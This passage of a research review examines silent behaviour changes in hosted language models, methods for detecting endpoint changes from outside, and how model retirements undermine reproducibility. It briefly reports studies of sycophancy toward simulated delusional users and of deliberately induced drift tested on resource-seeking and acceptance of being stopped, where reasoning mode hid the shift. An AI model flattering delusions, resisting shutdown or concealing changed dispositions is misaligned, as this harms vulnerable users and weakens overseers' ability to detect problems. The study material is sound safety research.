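Both sides agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed greatly in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the prime-number test and also found that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step. Chen and colleagues did not claim that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse, a rumour the company denied. James Zou, one of Chen's co-authors, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse.

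The change also matters to users whichever explanation is right. Chen and colleagues warn that a sudden change in accuracy or formatting can break software built on a model. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a change in behaviour and a loss of capability can affect users in very similar ways, because people build their work around prompts they found by trial and error. A developer whose program crashes on the new formatting marks gains little from knowing that the code between them has improved. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought the lack of release notes was possibly the more important issue.

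The March and June snapshots had different dated names, and OpenAI openly offered them as different versions, so the study doesn't show a hidden change. Users could keep requesting the March snapshot until OpenAI withdrew it, though the company maintained old snapshots for only a few months. To show that a snapshot changed under a fixed name, a researcher would need to test it repeatedly, which this study was not designed to do.

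### Disagreement with oneself as a baseline

Two versions of a model can give different answers by chance, since even one version doesn't always give the same answer twice. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance can't account for most of the change.

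A little algebra shows how to make the comparison exact. Suppose that for one question the March version gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$ and the June version gives it with probability $q_k$. Two independent replies, one from each version, differ with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k q_k$. Two replies from the March version differ with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, and two from the June version with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between versions leaves

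$$\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k q_k\Big) - \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2 + 1 - \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

The right-hand side is zero if the two versions answer with the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose the March version picks option A 90% of the time, the June version picks it 60% of the time, and both pick B the rest of the time. They disagree on 42% of paired replies, but their average self-disagreement is 33%, so 9 points reflect a difference between the versions. For GPT-3.5's opinions, the same subtraction gives $27 - 4.9 \approx 22$ points.

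The baseline has to come from the same task and settings. At temperature 0.1, answers to a survey question with a few options have little room to vary, but a long calculation can vary much more because one different token early on can change the result.

### One alias, two months apart

Later studies found similar changes behind aliases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) used SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas and talks to the tested model for 20 turns. A GPT-5 judge records negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

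SpiralBench tested gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same alias in early October and compared the results on the 14 opening prompts both tests used. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed.

The two tests might have differed in some other way. Kirgis and colleagues reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Fourteen conversations is also a small sample, and because the simulated user responds to what the model writes, a small early difference can grow as the conversation continues. But when they ran the same comparison on chatgpt-4o-latest, the results were about the same in August and October. A general difference between the tests should have affected both models, so an update behind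 the GPT-5 alias is the most likely explanation.

Kirgis and colleagues write that the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest changed although the version stayed the same, but that name is an alias, and the model behind it may have changed. Their result is a strong reason not to rely on an alias for a study that lasts more than a few weeks. Like the 2023 comparison, though, it doesn't show that a fixed snapshot changed.

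They also found that the API aliases did not reliably reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI's documentation describes both aliases as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

### Eighteen months of materials science

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) followed OpenAI's models for longer. Over 18 months, they repeatedly used the same prompts to have the models predict band gaps for the same compounds from their chemical formulas. A band gap is a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. They measured the typical size of the errors in electronvolts (eV) and reported the largest deviation from each model's average.

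| Model | Largest deviation from the average | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 13% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 1.3 |

Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change in the GPT-4o endpoint on 20 November 2024. They call this update undocumented, although they cite OpenAI for it. The smaller figures are harder to interpret because some of the variation could be chance, and the largest deviation in a series tends to grow with the number of measurements even if the model stays the same. Repeating the test several times on one day would show how much the results vary by chance, and so whether 9% is a lot. Whatever its cause, the GPT-4o result is a practical problem for a chemist who screens thousands of compounds over several months, because predictions made before and after the change are not comparable.

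### Calibrating a measure of drift

The missing baseline is the subject of a preprint from October 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that earlier studies of deployed models, including those on GPT-4 and the GPT-5 alias, don't state how small a change they could have detected. He treats a test of a model like a laboratory scale, which needs checking before anyone trusts a reading. His procedure has four parts:

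1. Compare two independent samples from the same model. The average difference should be zero, and its spread shows how much apparent drift is noise.
2. Change the model by known amounts and see whether the measured drift grows with them.
3. Work out how much of the noise comes from the tested model and how much from the judge that scores it.
4. If the test finds no change, report how large a change it could have missed.

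Kaplan names Chen and colleagues' figures of 2.8% and 7.0% as the closest published counterpart to his first step. The second step requires a model that the researcher can alter, so he fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, a chosen share of which was subtly harmful. He then tested, among other things, whether the models sought more resources than a task needed and whether they accepted being stopped.

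Two of Kaplan's three question sets contain 30 questions in six wordings each, for 180 prompts. These prompts are not independent, because a model that answers one wording badly will probably answer the others badly too. If answers to different wordings had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 180 prompts would provide only as much evidence as $180/(1 + 5 \times 0.5) \approx 51$ independent ones. Kaplan therefore calculates his margins of error from whole questions rather than individual prompts. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

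He also argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge scores the model before and after a change, which is only partly true. By the earlier formula for a judge that recognises good answers at a rate $s$ and bad ones at a rate $q$, if the true share of good answers changes from $w_1$ to $w_2$, the measured change is $(w_2 - w_1)(s + q - 1)$. The constant part of the bias cancels, but with $s = q = 0.8$ a ten-point change is measured as six points.

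Kaplan's most surprising result is that Qwen's answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew, but only with reasoning switched off. When Qwen reasoned before answering, as it normally does, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, even though its internal activations had shifted steadily. The same weights can therefore look stable or changed depending on one setting, so a comparison of two versions should test both modes where possible.

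The result comes from one small model and from drift that Kaplan induced on purpose, so it may not apply to a provider's ordinary updates. It would also be hard to check on a hosted model that always reasons, such as GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders can compare only the answers that two versions give after reasoning.

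## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

To detect a change behind a model name that should always refer to the same model, a researcher has to query the endpoint repeatedly and decide when its answers have changed more than chance would explain. Answers can vary randomly even at temperature zero.

### Why identical requests return different results

At temperature zero a model picks its most likely token at every step, so the same request should always return the same text. Hosted models often return different text, and the cause starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

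Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. According to a passage Willison quotes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main reason nearly all endpoints' outputs vary is that load, and therefore batch size, varies. Other people's traffic can therefore alter a researcher's answer. The number and type of processors also affect the output, as experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* show, and a provider may route two identical requests to different machines.

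These differences are tiny and usually harmless. They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a rounding error can then change which one ranks first, and with it the rest of the answer. Models that reason before they answer are especially prone to this.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. He asked each question three times at temperature zero. When one provider served all the repeats, the answers to a question were identical in 90.4% of cases. When he pooled answers from different providers of the same model, the figure fell to 84.5%.

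A single answer that changes overnight is weak evidence of an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the model's answer the next day failed one. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but its repeated runs of the same prompt also varied. If each attempt had a 10% chance of failing, an unchanged model would produce a pass followed by a failure 9% of the time. The study tried 25 prompts on several models, which gave this pattern many chances to appear.

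### Model equality testing

A sounder approach is to compare whole distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a reference $P$ and from the endpoint $Q$, and test the hypothesis that

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt $x$ in the set. If the endpoint serves an open-weight model, the reference can be a private copy of the weights. With a closed model it has to be the same endpoint at an earlier date.

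The test scores the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. Let $\bar{k}_{PP}$ be the average similarity of two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ that of two endpoint answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ that of one answer from each. The distance between the two distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

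As an invented example, suppose reference answers match one another at 30% of positions, endpoint answers match one another at 34%, and mixed pairs match at 28%. Then $D = 0.30 + 0.34 - 0.56 = 0.08$. To test whether this $D$ is large, the researcher pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates $D$, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give 0.08 or more, noise is an unlikely explanation.

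Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open-weight models that they had altered themselves. They quantised some, storing the weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarked others, which biases the choice of words so that a provider can later recognise its own text. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, unless both came from the Llama family.

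They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while those at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) Together AI had said publicly that it used quantisation, so a pass doesn't prove that a provider serves the original weights.

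A failed test doesn't prove that an endpoint is worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs differed greatly in wording but hardly at all in accuracy.

### Tracking log probabilities

Long answers make this test too expensive to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, replaced them with the log probabilities of a single token. Their test works as follows:

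1. Send the endpoint the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and request the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Repeat this $N$ times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. List every token that appears in any reply. Where a reply omits one, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probabilities within each period, which gives $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$.
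5. Take the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

6. Pool the replies from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups and recalculate $S$. Repeat many times. The $p$-value is the share of random splits whose $S$ is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose there are only two tokens. Their averages are −0.10 and −2.40 in the first period, and −0.12 and −2.90 in the second. Then

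$$S = \frac{|-0.10 + 0.12| + |-2.40 + 2.90|}{2} = \frac{0.02 + 0.50}{2} = 0.26.$$

Almost all of this comes from the less likely token, whose probability fell from about 9.1% to 5.5%. A researcher would need about 800 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing that drop from the text alone.

Whether 0.26 indicates a change depends on the noise. GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages for two weeks in August 2025. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.26, the endpoint has probably changed. If 300 do, that much variation is normal for its log probabilities.

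To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The accuracy in the table is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
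| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour, while a full test needs ten from each period. The price advantage is much clearer than the advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions, because the two methods' margins of error for accuracy overlap. Model equality testing did badly partly because many of the alterations were far smaller than those it was designed to catch. It reliably detected the removal of weights only when half of them were removed, whereas log probabilities revealed the removal of one in a thousand. All three methods had trouble detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that barely changes the weights.

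### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The 0.26 in the example above would not have counted, however small its $p$-value.

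They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events is probably a little lower. Thirty-four were on open-weight models. Of the other three, one was on xAI's Grok 4 and one was on GPT-4o served by Microsoft Azure.

Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so the raw count exaggerates the contrast. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, open-weight endpoints changed about 1.1 times a year and closed ones about 0.3 times, which is still a large gap. Published weights don't change, but a company that hosts them can change the software, the precision or the system prompt, so only someone who runs a private copy is protected from such changes.

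OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (monitored from June to December), showed no change over a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate for all providers, they would have shown about six changes in that time, so OpenAI's endpoints seem to have been more stable than most. But zero observed changes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year, and smaller shifts could have fallen below the detection threshold.

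After noticing changes, the researchers asked several providers about them. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### A test that needs only text

Many endpoints return no log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied.

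Let $\delta$ be the lead of the top token over its rival, measured on the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. At temperature $T$, the top token's share of the choices between the two is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.01$, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If a small update then gives one of them a lead of 0.05, that token appears 99.3% of the time. If the update had instead reduced its lead from 1 to 0.95, the token would appear practically every time both before and after, and the change would go unseen. Small changes are therefore visible at near-ties. Rounding and batch noise, which spoil ordinary comparisons, help to reveal these near-ties.

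To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check takes only three answers per prompt. They compare the two sets of answers using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share. If a prompt's reference answers are split evenly between two tokens and the three new answers all agree, the distance is 0.5. With an unchanged model, this would happen on any one prompt in a quarter of checks, but on all five in only about one check in a thousand.

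On altered open-weight models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best other method that needs only text reached 0.61 at the same cost.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one on 29 January 2026. Together AI announced that change, so detecting it confirms that the detector works but does not reveal a hidden update.

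### What an alarm leaves open

Nobody knows how many of the alarms in these two monitoring studies were false, or how many real changes the detectors missed. No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes found through log probabilities. In at least one of them, on an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens' spelling changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

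An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, since new weights, an edited system prompt, different processors and a software upgrade can all change the first token. It doesn't show that the model follows instructions any worse, either. Chauvin and colleagues present their test as a cheap first warning that should trigger a fuller investigation. For a study of instruction following, that would mean sending the saved prompts again and scoring the responses with the original checking program.

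Coverage is another problem, since only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This makes each check through OpenRouter more expensive. Strong closed models are the hardest to monitor. GPT-6 Astra lacks the settings that the one-token methods need, so a researcher would have to run model equality testing on its final answers, which costs more.

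A more fundamental problem is that outsiders have no reference weights for closed models. Comparing an endpoint's replies with last month's can show that the endpoint has changed since then, but it can't show that last month's replies came from the named model. Another provider's copy is a poor substitute for reference weights. Bruckner compared answers to his one-word questions on a scale where two halves of one model's answers typically differ by 0.14 and two different models by 0.46. GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own API differed by 0.39. He notes that such gaps can have innocent causes, such as an updated version or a caching layer. His method needs a trusted reference, which for a closed model is normally the developer's own endpoint, so it doesn't help when that endpoint is the one under suspicion.

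### An all-zero result from GPT-4o

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) makes the much stronger claim that OpenAI silently changed the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between May and June 2026.

In his experiment, GPT-4o is the judge. Another model answers tasks using one of 11 strategies, which are short instructions such as a request to work step by step, and GPT-4o compares each answer with one written under a fixed baseline strategy. A win raises the strategy's weight by 8% and a loss lowers it by 4%, and strategies with higher weights come up more often. Liu trained the weights on one kind of task ($A$), continued on another kind ($B$), and compared the result with weights trained on $B$ alone:

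$$\gamma_{A \to B} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{A \to B} - \mathbf{w}_B \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_B \rVert}.$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, the training on $A$ had no detectable effect. In May, eight runs from text tasks to visual tasks gave $\gamma$ values between 0.74 and 1.74, with an average of 1.18. In June, Liu repeated the experiment and got exactly zero in all eight runs, in both directions. He concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

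A fault in the experiment explains the zeros better. Every verdict, win or loss, changes a weight, so even a judge with no sensible preferences would change the weights. A strategy that won all 30 rounds on $A$, for example, would enter the second stage with about ten times its original weight relative to the others. The two sets of weights should match exactly only if no weight changed. That could happen if the judge's replies were empty, contained an error message or came in a format the program couldn't read, and the program skipped them.

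Liu's other results support the same conclusion. With a Qwen model as judge, 25 of 30 runs gave zero and the average was 0.187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, 29 of 30 runs gave zero, and the remaining one must have been close to 1. The results were therefore usually either zero or near the May level, whereas a judge whose preferences had weakened should produce small values in between. In a separate accuracy check, GPT-4o produced exactly equal weights and an accuracy of zero, and Liu did exclude that result as a data artefact.

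He also reran the experiment on 27 June with the same snapshot, and all ten runs gave strong effects again. A permanent update would have kept the effects at zero. OpenAI could have changed the model and then changed it back, but a temporary fault needs fewer assumptions. The original batches went through api2d, a proxy that passes requests on, and the rerun went through another service, DMXAPI. In one place, the paper describes a DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API, but in another it says no such replication was attempted.

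Proxies are a known source of error. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models, and found that one seller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 endpoints gave answers statistically different from the official ones. A substituted model could explain a shift in the judge's preferences. Substitution alone wouldn't explain exact zeros, because the substituted model would still return verdicts.

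Liu reports a $p$-value below 0.0001 for the difference between May and June. That rules out chance, but all eight June runs used the same program and proxy, so a fault in either would have spoiled every run. The raw replies could settle the question by showing whether the June judge returned any readable verdicts. Including a control pair with an obvious winner in each run would have revealed a broken judge on the first day.

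### Anthropic's three bugs

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic confirmed that infrastructure bugs had changed its models' behaviour. Three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, fix deployed from 4 September | Worse replies |
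| Wrong configuration during token generation | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the search for the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August, rolled back 4 to 12 September | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change by Anthropic on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The rate also depended on where researchers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

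Routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. In a test with long conversations, the fault would have affected some conversations throughout and others not at all. Repeating a question within one affected conversation would have made the fault look like a stable property of the model.

The compiler bug could look like ordinary noise because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug had been hidden by a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 because its system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting researchers choose for stability.

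Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problems would also have been hard to detect with a public benchmark. If misrouted replies failed 20 percentage points more often and 16% of requests were misrouted throughout the test, the score would drop by 3.2 points. That is less than the margin of error of about 3.4 points for a score near 80% on a test the size of IFEval.

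Hourly checks of log probabilities would probably have missed the routing fault as well, even on an endpoint that returned them, because these detectors are good at detecting changes that affect every request but poor at detecting changes that affect only a few. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, about one hourly request every five days would have gone to the wrong server. If it had affected 16% for a whole day, about four of the 24 replies would have come from the wrong server. $S$ would then have risen above 1.0 only if those replies differed from normal by more than 6 on the log scale, a 500-fold change in probability.

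User complaints led Anthropic to discover the bugs. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and it started investigating late that month. It announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its status-page record of the incident. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

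Anthropic attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone and says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders could not verify this, since worse replies under the same model name could also have come from new weights or a cheaper, quantised version. Researchers who collected answers from these models that summer can use the dates to identify which answers are suspect. The postmortem doesn't identify the individual requests that went wrong, so the safe course is to collect all the suspect answers again, if the model is still available.

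## When the studied model is withdrawn

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed users of Codex, its family of models for writing code, to say it would shut the models down that Thursday. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Who is still using Codex?*, includes the text of the email. OpenAI had offered Codex as a free trial since 2021. It advised everyone to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could also write code, but some users couldn't simply switch. One had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could take only 4,096.

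Many researchers depended on Codex. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a commentary on the shutdown, counted 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. This is a rough measure, because a paper can mention Codex without relying on it, and many papers name their models only in the main text. The research extended beyond code, and Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people used Codex for all sorts of other purposes. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, lists the largest Codex model, code-davinci-002, as a base model, meaning it was not trained to follow instructions. Researchers who study instruction following need such models as controls to see what that training adds.

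According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to protests by writing that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply, and OpenAI gave those it chose access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June, so the model was still running then. OpenAI lists two shutdown dates for it, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. Researchers probably lost access on the later date, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

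### What became of AlpacaFarm's models

AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators ran on three OpenAI models, which OpenAI shut down one by one.

| Model | Part in AlpacaFarm | Shutdown | Annotators still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (Davinci003) | 4 annotators, all reference answers | 4 January 2024 | 9 of 13 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (ChatGPT) | 4 annotators | 13 September 2024 | 5 of 13 |
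| gpt-4-0314 (GPT-4) | 5 annotators | 26 March 2026 | None |

Nobody has been able to repeat the whole simulation since 4 January 2024, less than a year after Dubois and colleagues published it. Researchers can still repeat the training, because LLaMA 7B is an open-weight model and the preferences are saved in a file. But those preferences compare answers from only one starting model. Testing whether the methods rank the same way with a larger starting model requires labels for that model's answers, which the original annotators can't supply.

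OpenAI suggested replacing text-davinci-003 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had its own shutdown date of 28 September 2026. The fine-tuned GPT-3 from *Self-Instruct* also became unavailable on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI shut down its original fine-tuning service and every model made with it. GPT-4 Turbo, which is both the judge and the reference model in AlpacaEval 2, lasted longer, but OpenAI scheduled its last snapshot for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

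### OpenAI's current schedule

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

The GPT-5 and o3 snapshots will shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the shutdown. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) found that the date was unchanged as of 1 December. The main GPT-5 snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, will have been available for 16 months, compared with three years for gpt-4-0314.

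OpenAI will withdraw the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. It gave notice on 14 October, three months ahead, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. One of these snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is the one Liu accused OpenAI of silently changing, so anyone who wants to test that claim on the live model has until the withdrawal date.

OpenAI is also closing services that researchers use with its models. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning, which let customers train a private version of a closed model on their own examples, to new customers. Existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027, and the models they have already trained will work only until OpenAI shuts down the underlying model. In *Deprecation notice*, another thread on the developer forum, a user listed the models due to remain after the shutdowns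 announced by July 2026 and marked four as open to fine-tuning. All four are GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI will shut down on 14 January. Experiments like *Self-Instruct*, in which researchers change a closed model's training and observe the effect, will then be much harder to run through OpenAI.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI was due to close Evals, its service for setting up and running evaluations, and another service that stored reusable prompts. Researchers who kept their test items or prompts only on OpenAI's platform had to copy them elsewhere before then.

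A request to a model that OpenAI has shut down returns an error, so the researcher notices. Google instead redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), requests for gemini-2.5-pro go to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December 2026. A study still collecting answers at that point would get no error, and its data would contain answers from both models.

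### Leaving ChatGPT, losing an alias, losing a snapshot

A company can remove a model from its consumer app, remove one of the model's names from the API, or shut down a dated snapshot. OpenAI did all three to GPT-4o at different times.

| Date | What OpenAI removed | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | All API access |
| 17 February 2026 | The alias chatgpt-4o-latest | Dated snapshots in the API |
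| 23 October 2026 | The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Two later snapshots |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | No GPT-4o snapshot for text on the standard API |

When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it said that nothing was changing in the API. The headlines of Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) suggest that the model was disappearing altogether, though both articles explain that API access continued. Researchers who used a GPT-4o snapshot through the API had lost nothing at that point.

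Removing an alias can still end a line of research. Kirgis and colleagues had compared how GPT-4o behaved in ChatGPT with how chatgpt-4o-latest behaved. OpenAI removed both within four days of each other, so nobody can repeat the comparison. The dated snapshots are poor substitutes because they may not match the version that ChatGPT used.

OpenAI's notices have added to the confusion. Its April 2026 email, included in *Deprecation notice*, listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot it pointed to, and users complained that they couldn't tell whether the snapshot would be retired too. OpenAI's list of retirements now includes both.

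### Retired models in biomedical papers

Two studies from September 2026 measured how model retirement affects research. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers published from January 2022 to March 2026. They had GPT-4o read 61,077 abstracts and extract the name of any language model applied to a biomedical task. In a human check of 50 abstracts, the extraction was 96% accurate.

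They dropped abstracts that named only a product or family, such as "ChatGPT", and kept the 50 most common models. This left 5,242 papers with 8,931 uses of a model, where a paper that used two models counts as two uses. They then compared each paper's publication date with the retirement dates of the models it used.

Commercial closed models made up 78% of the uses. In 42% of all uses, the model had already been retired when the paper was published or was due to be retired within two years. In 256 cases, or 3%, it had been retired before publication. The figures vary widely by model.

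| Model | Papers | Average days from publication to retirement | Published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 660 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 708 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 345 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 172 | 98 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 58 | 43 |

The true share is probably higher than 42%, because Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one. If every paper that used them had appeared within two years of that date, the share would be 58%. Some of those papers are older, so the corrected figure is between 42% and 58%.

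The study also assigns one retirement date to each model, which is too late for papers that used an early snapshot. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it uses 23 October 2026, but a researcher who pinned gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 lost that snapshot more than two years earlier. Researchers rarely name the snapshot in an abstract, so this method can't correct the error.

Wolfrath and colleagues measured how many of the papers are, or soon will be, impossible to rerun exactly. They did not try to replicate any, and findings from these papers may still hold on other models. Their own study has the same weakness, because they extracted the names with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through Microsoft Azure. OpenAI's own API will stop serving that snapshot in January.

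### Four of eight models gone in a month

For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly asked eight open-weight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, to see whether each model returned the same list every time. Sarkar sent all the requests through one commercial endpoint between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight models. Sarkar discovered this on 17 August, when an audit of all fifteen models named in the study found that ten were no longer available.

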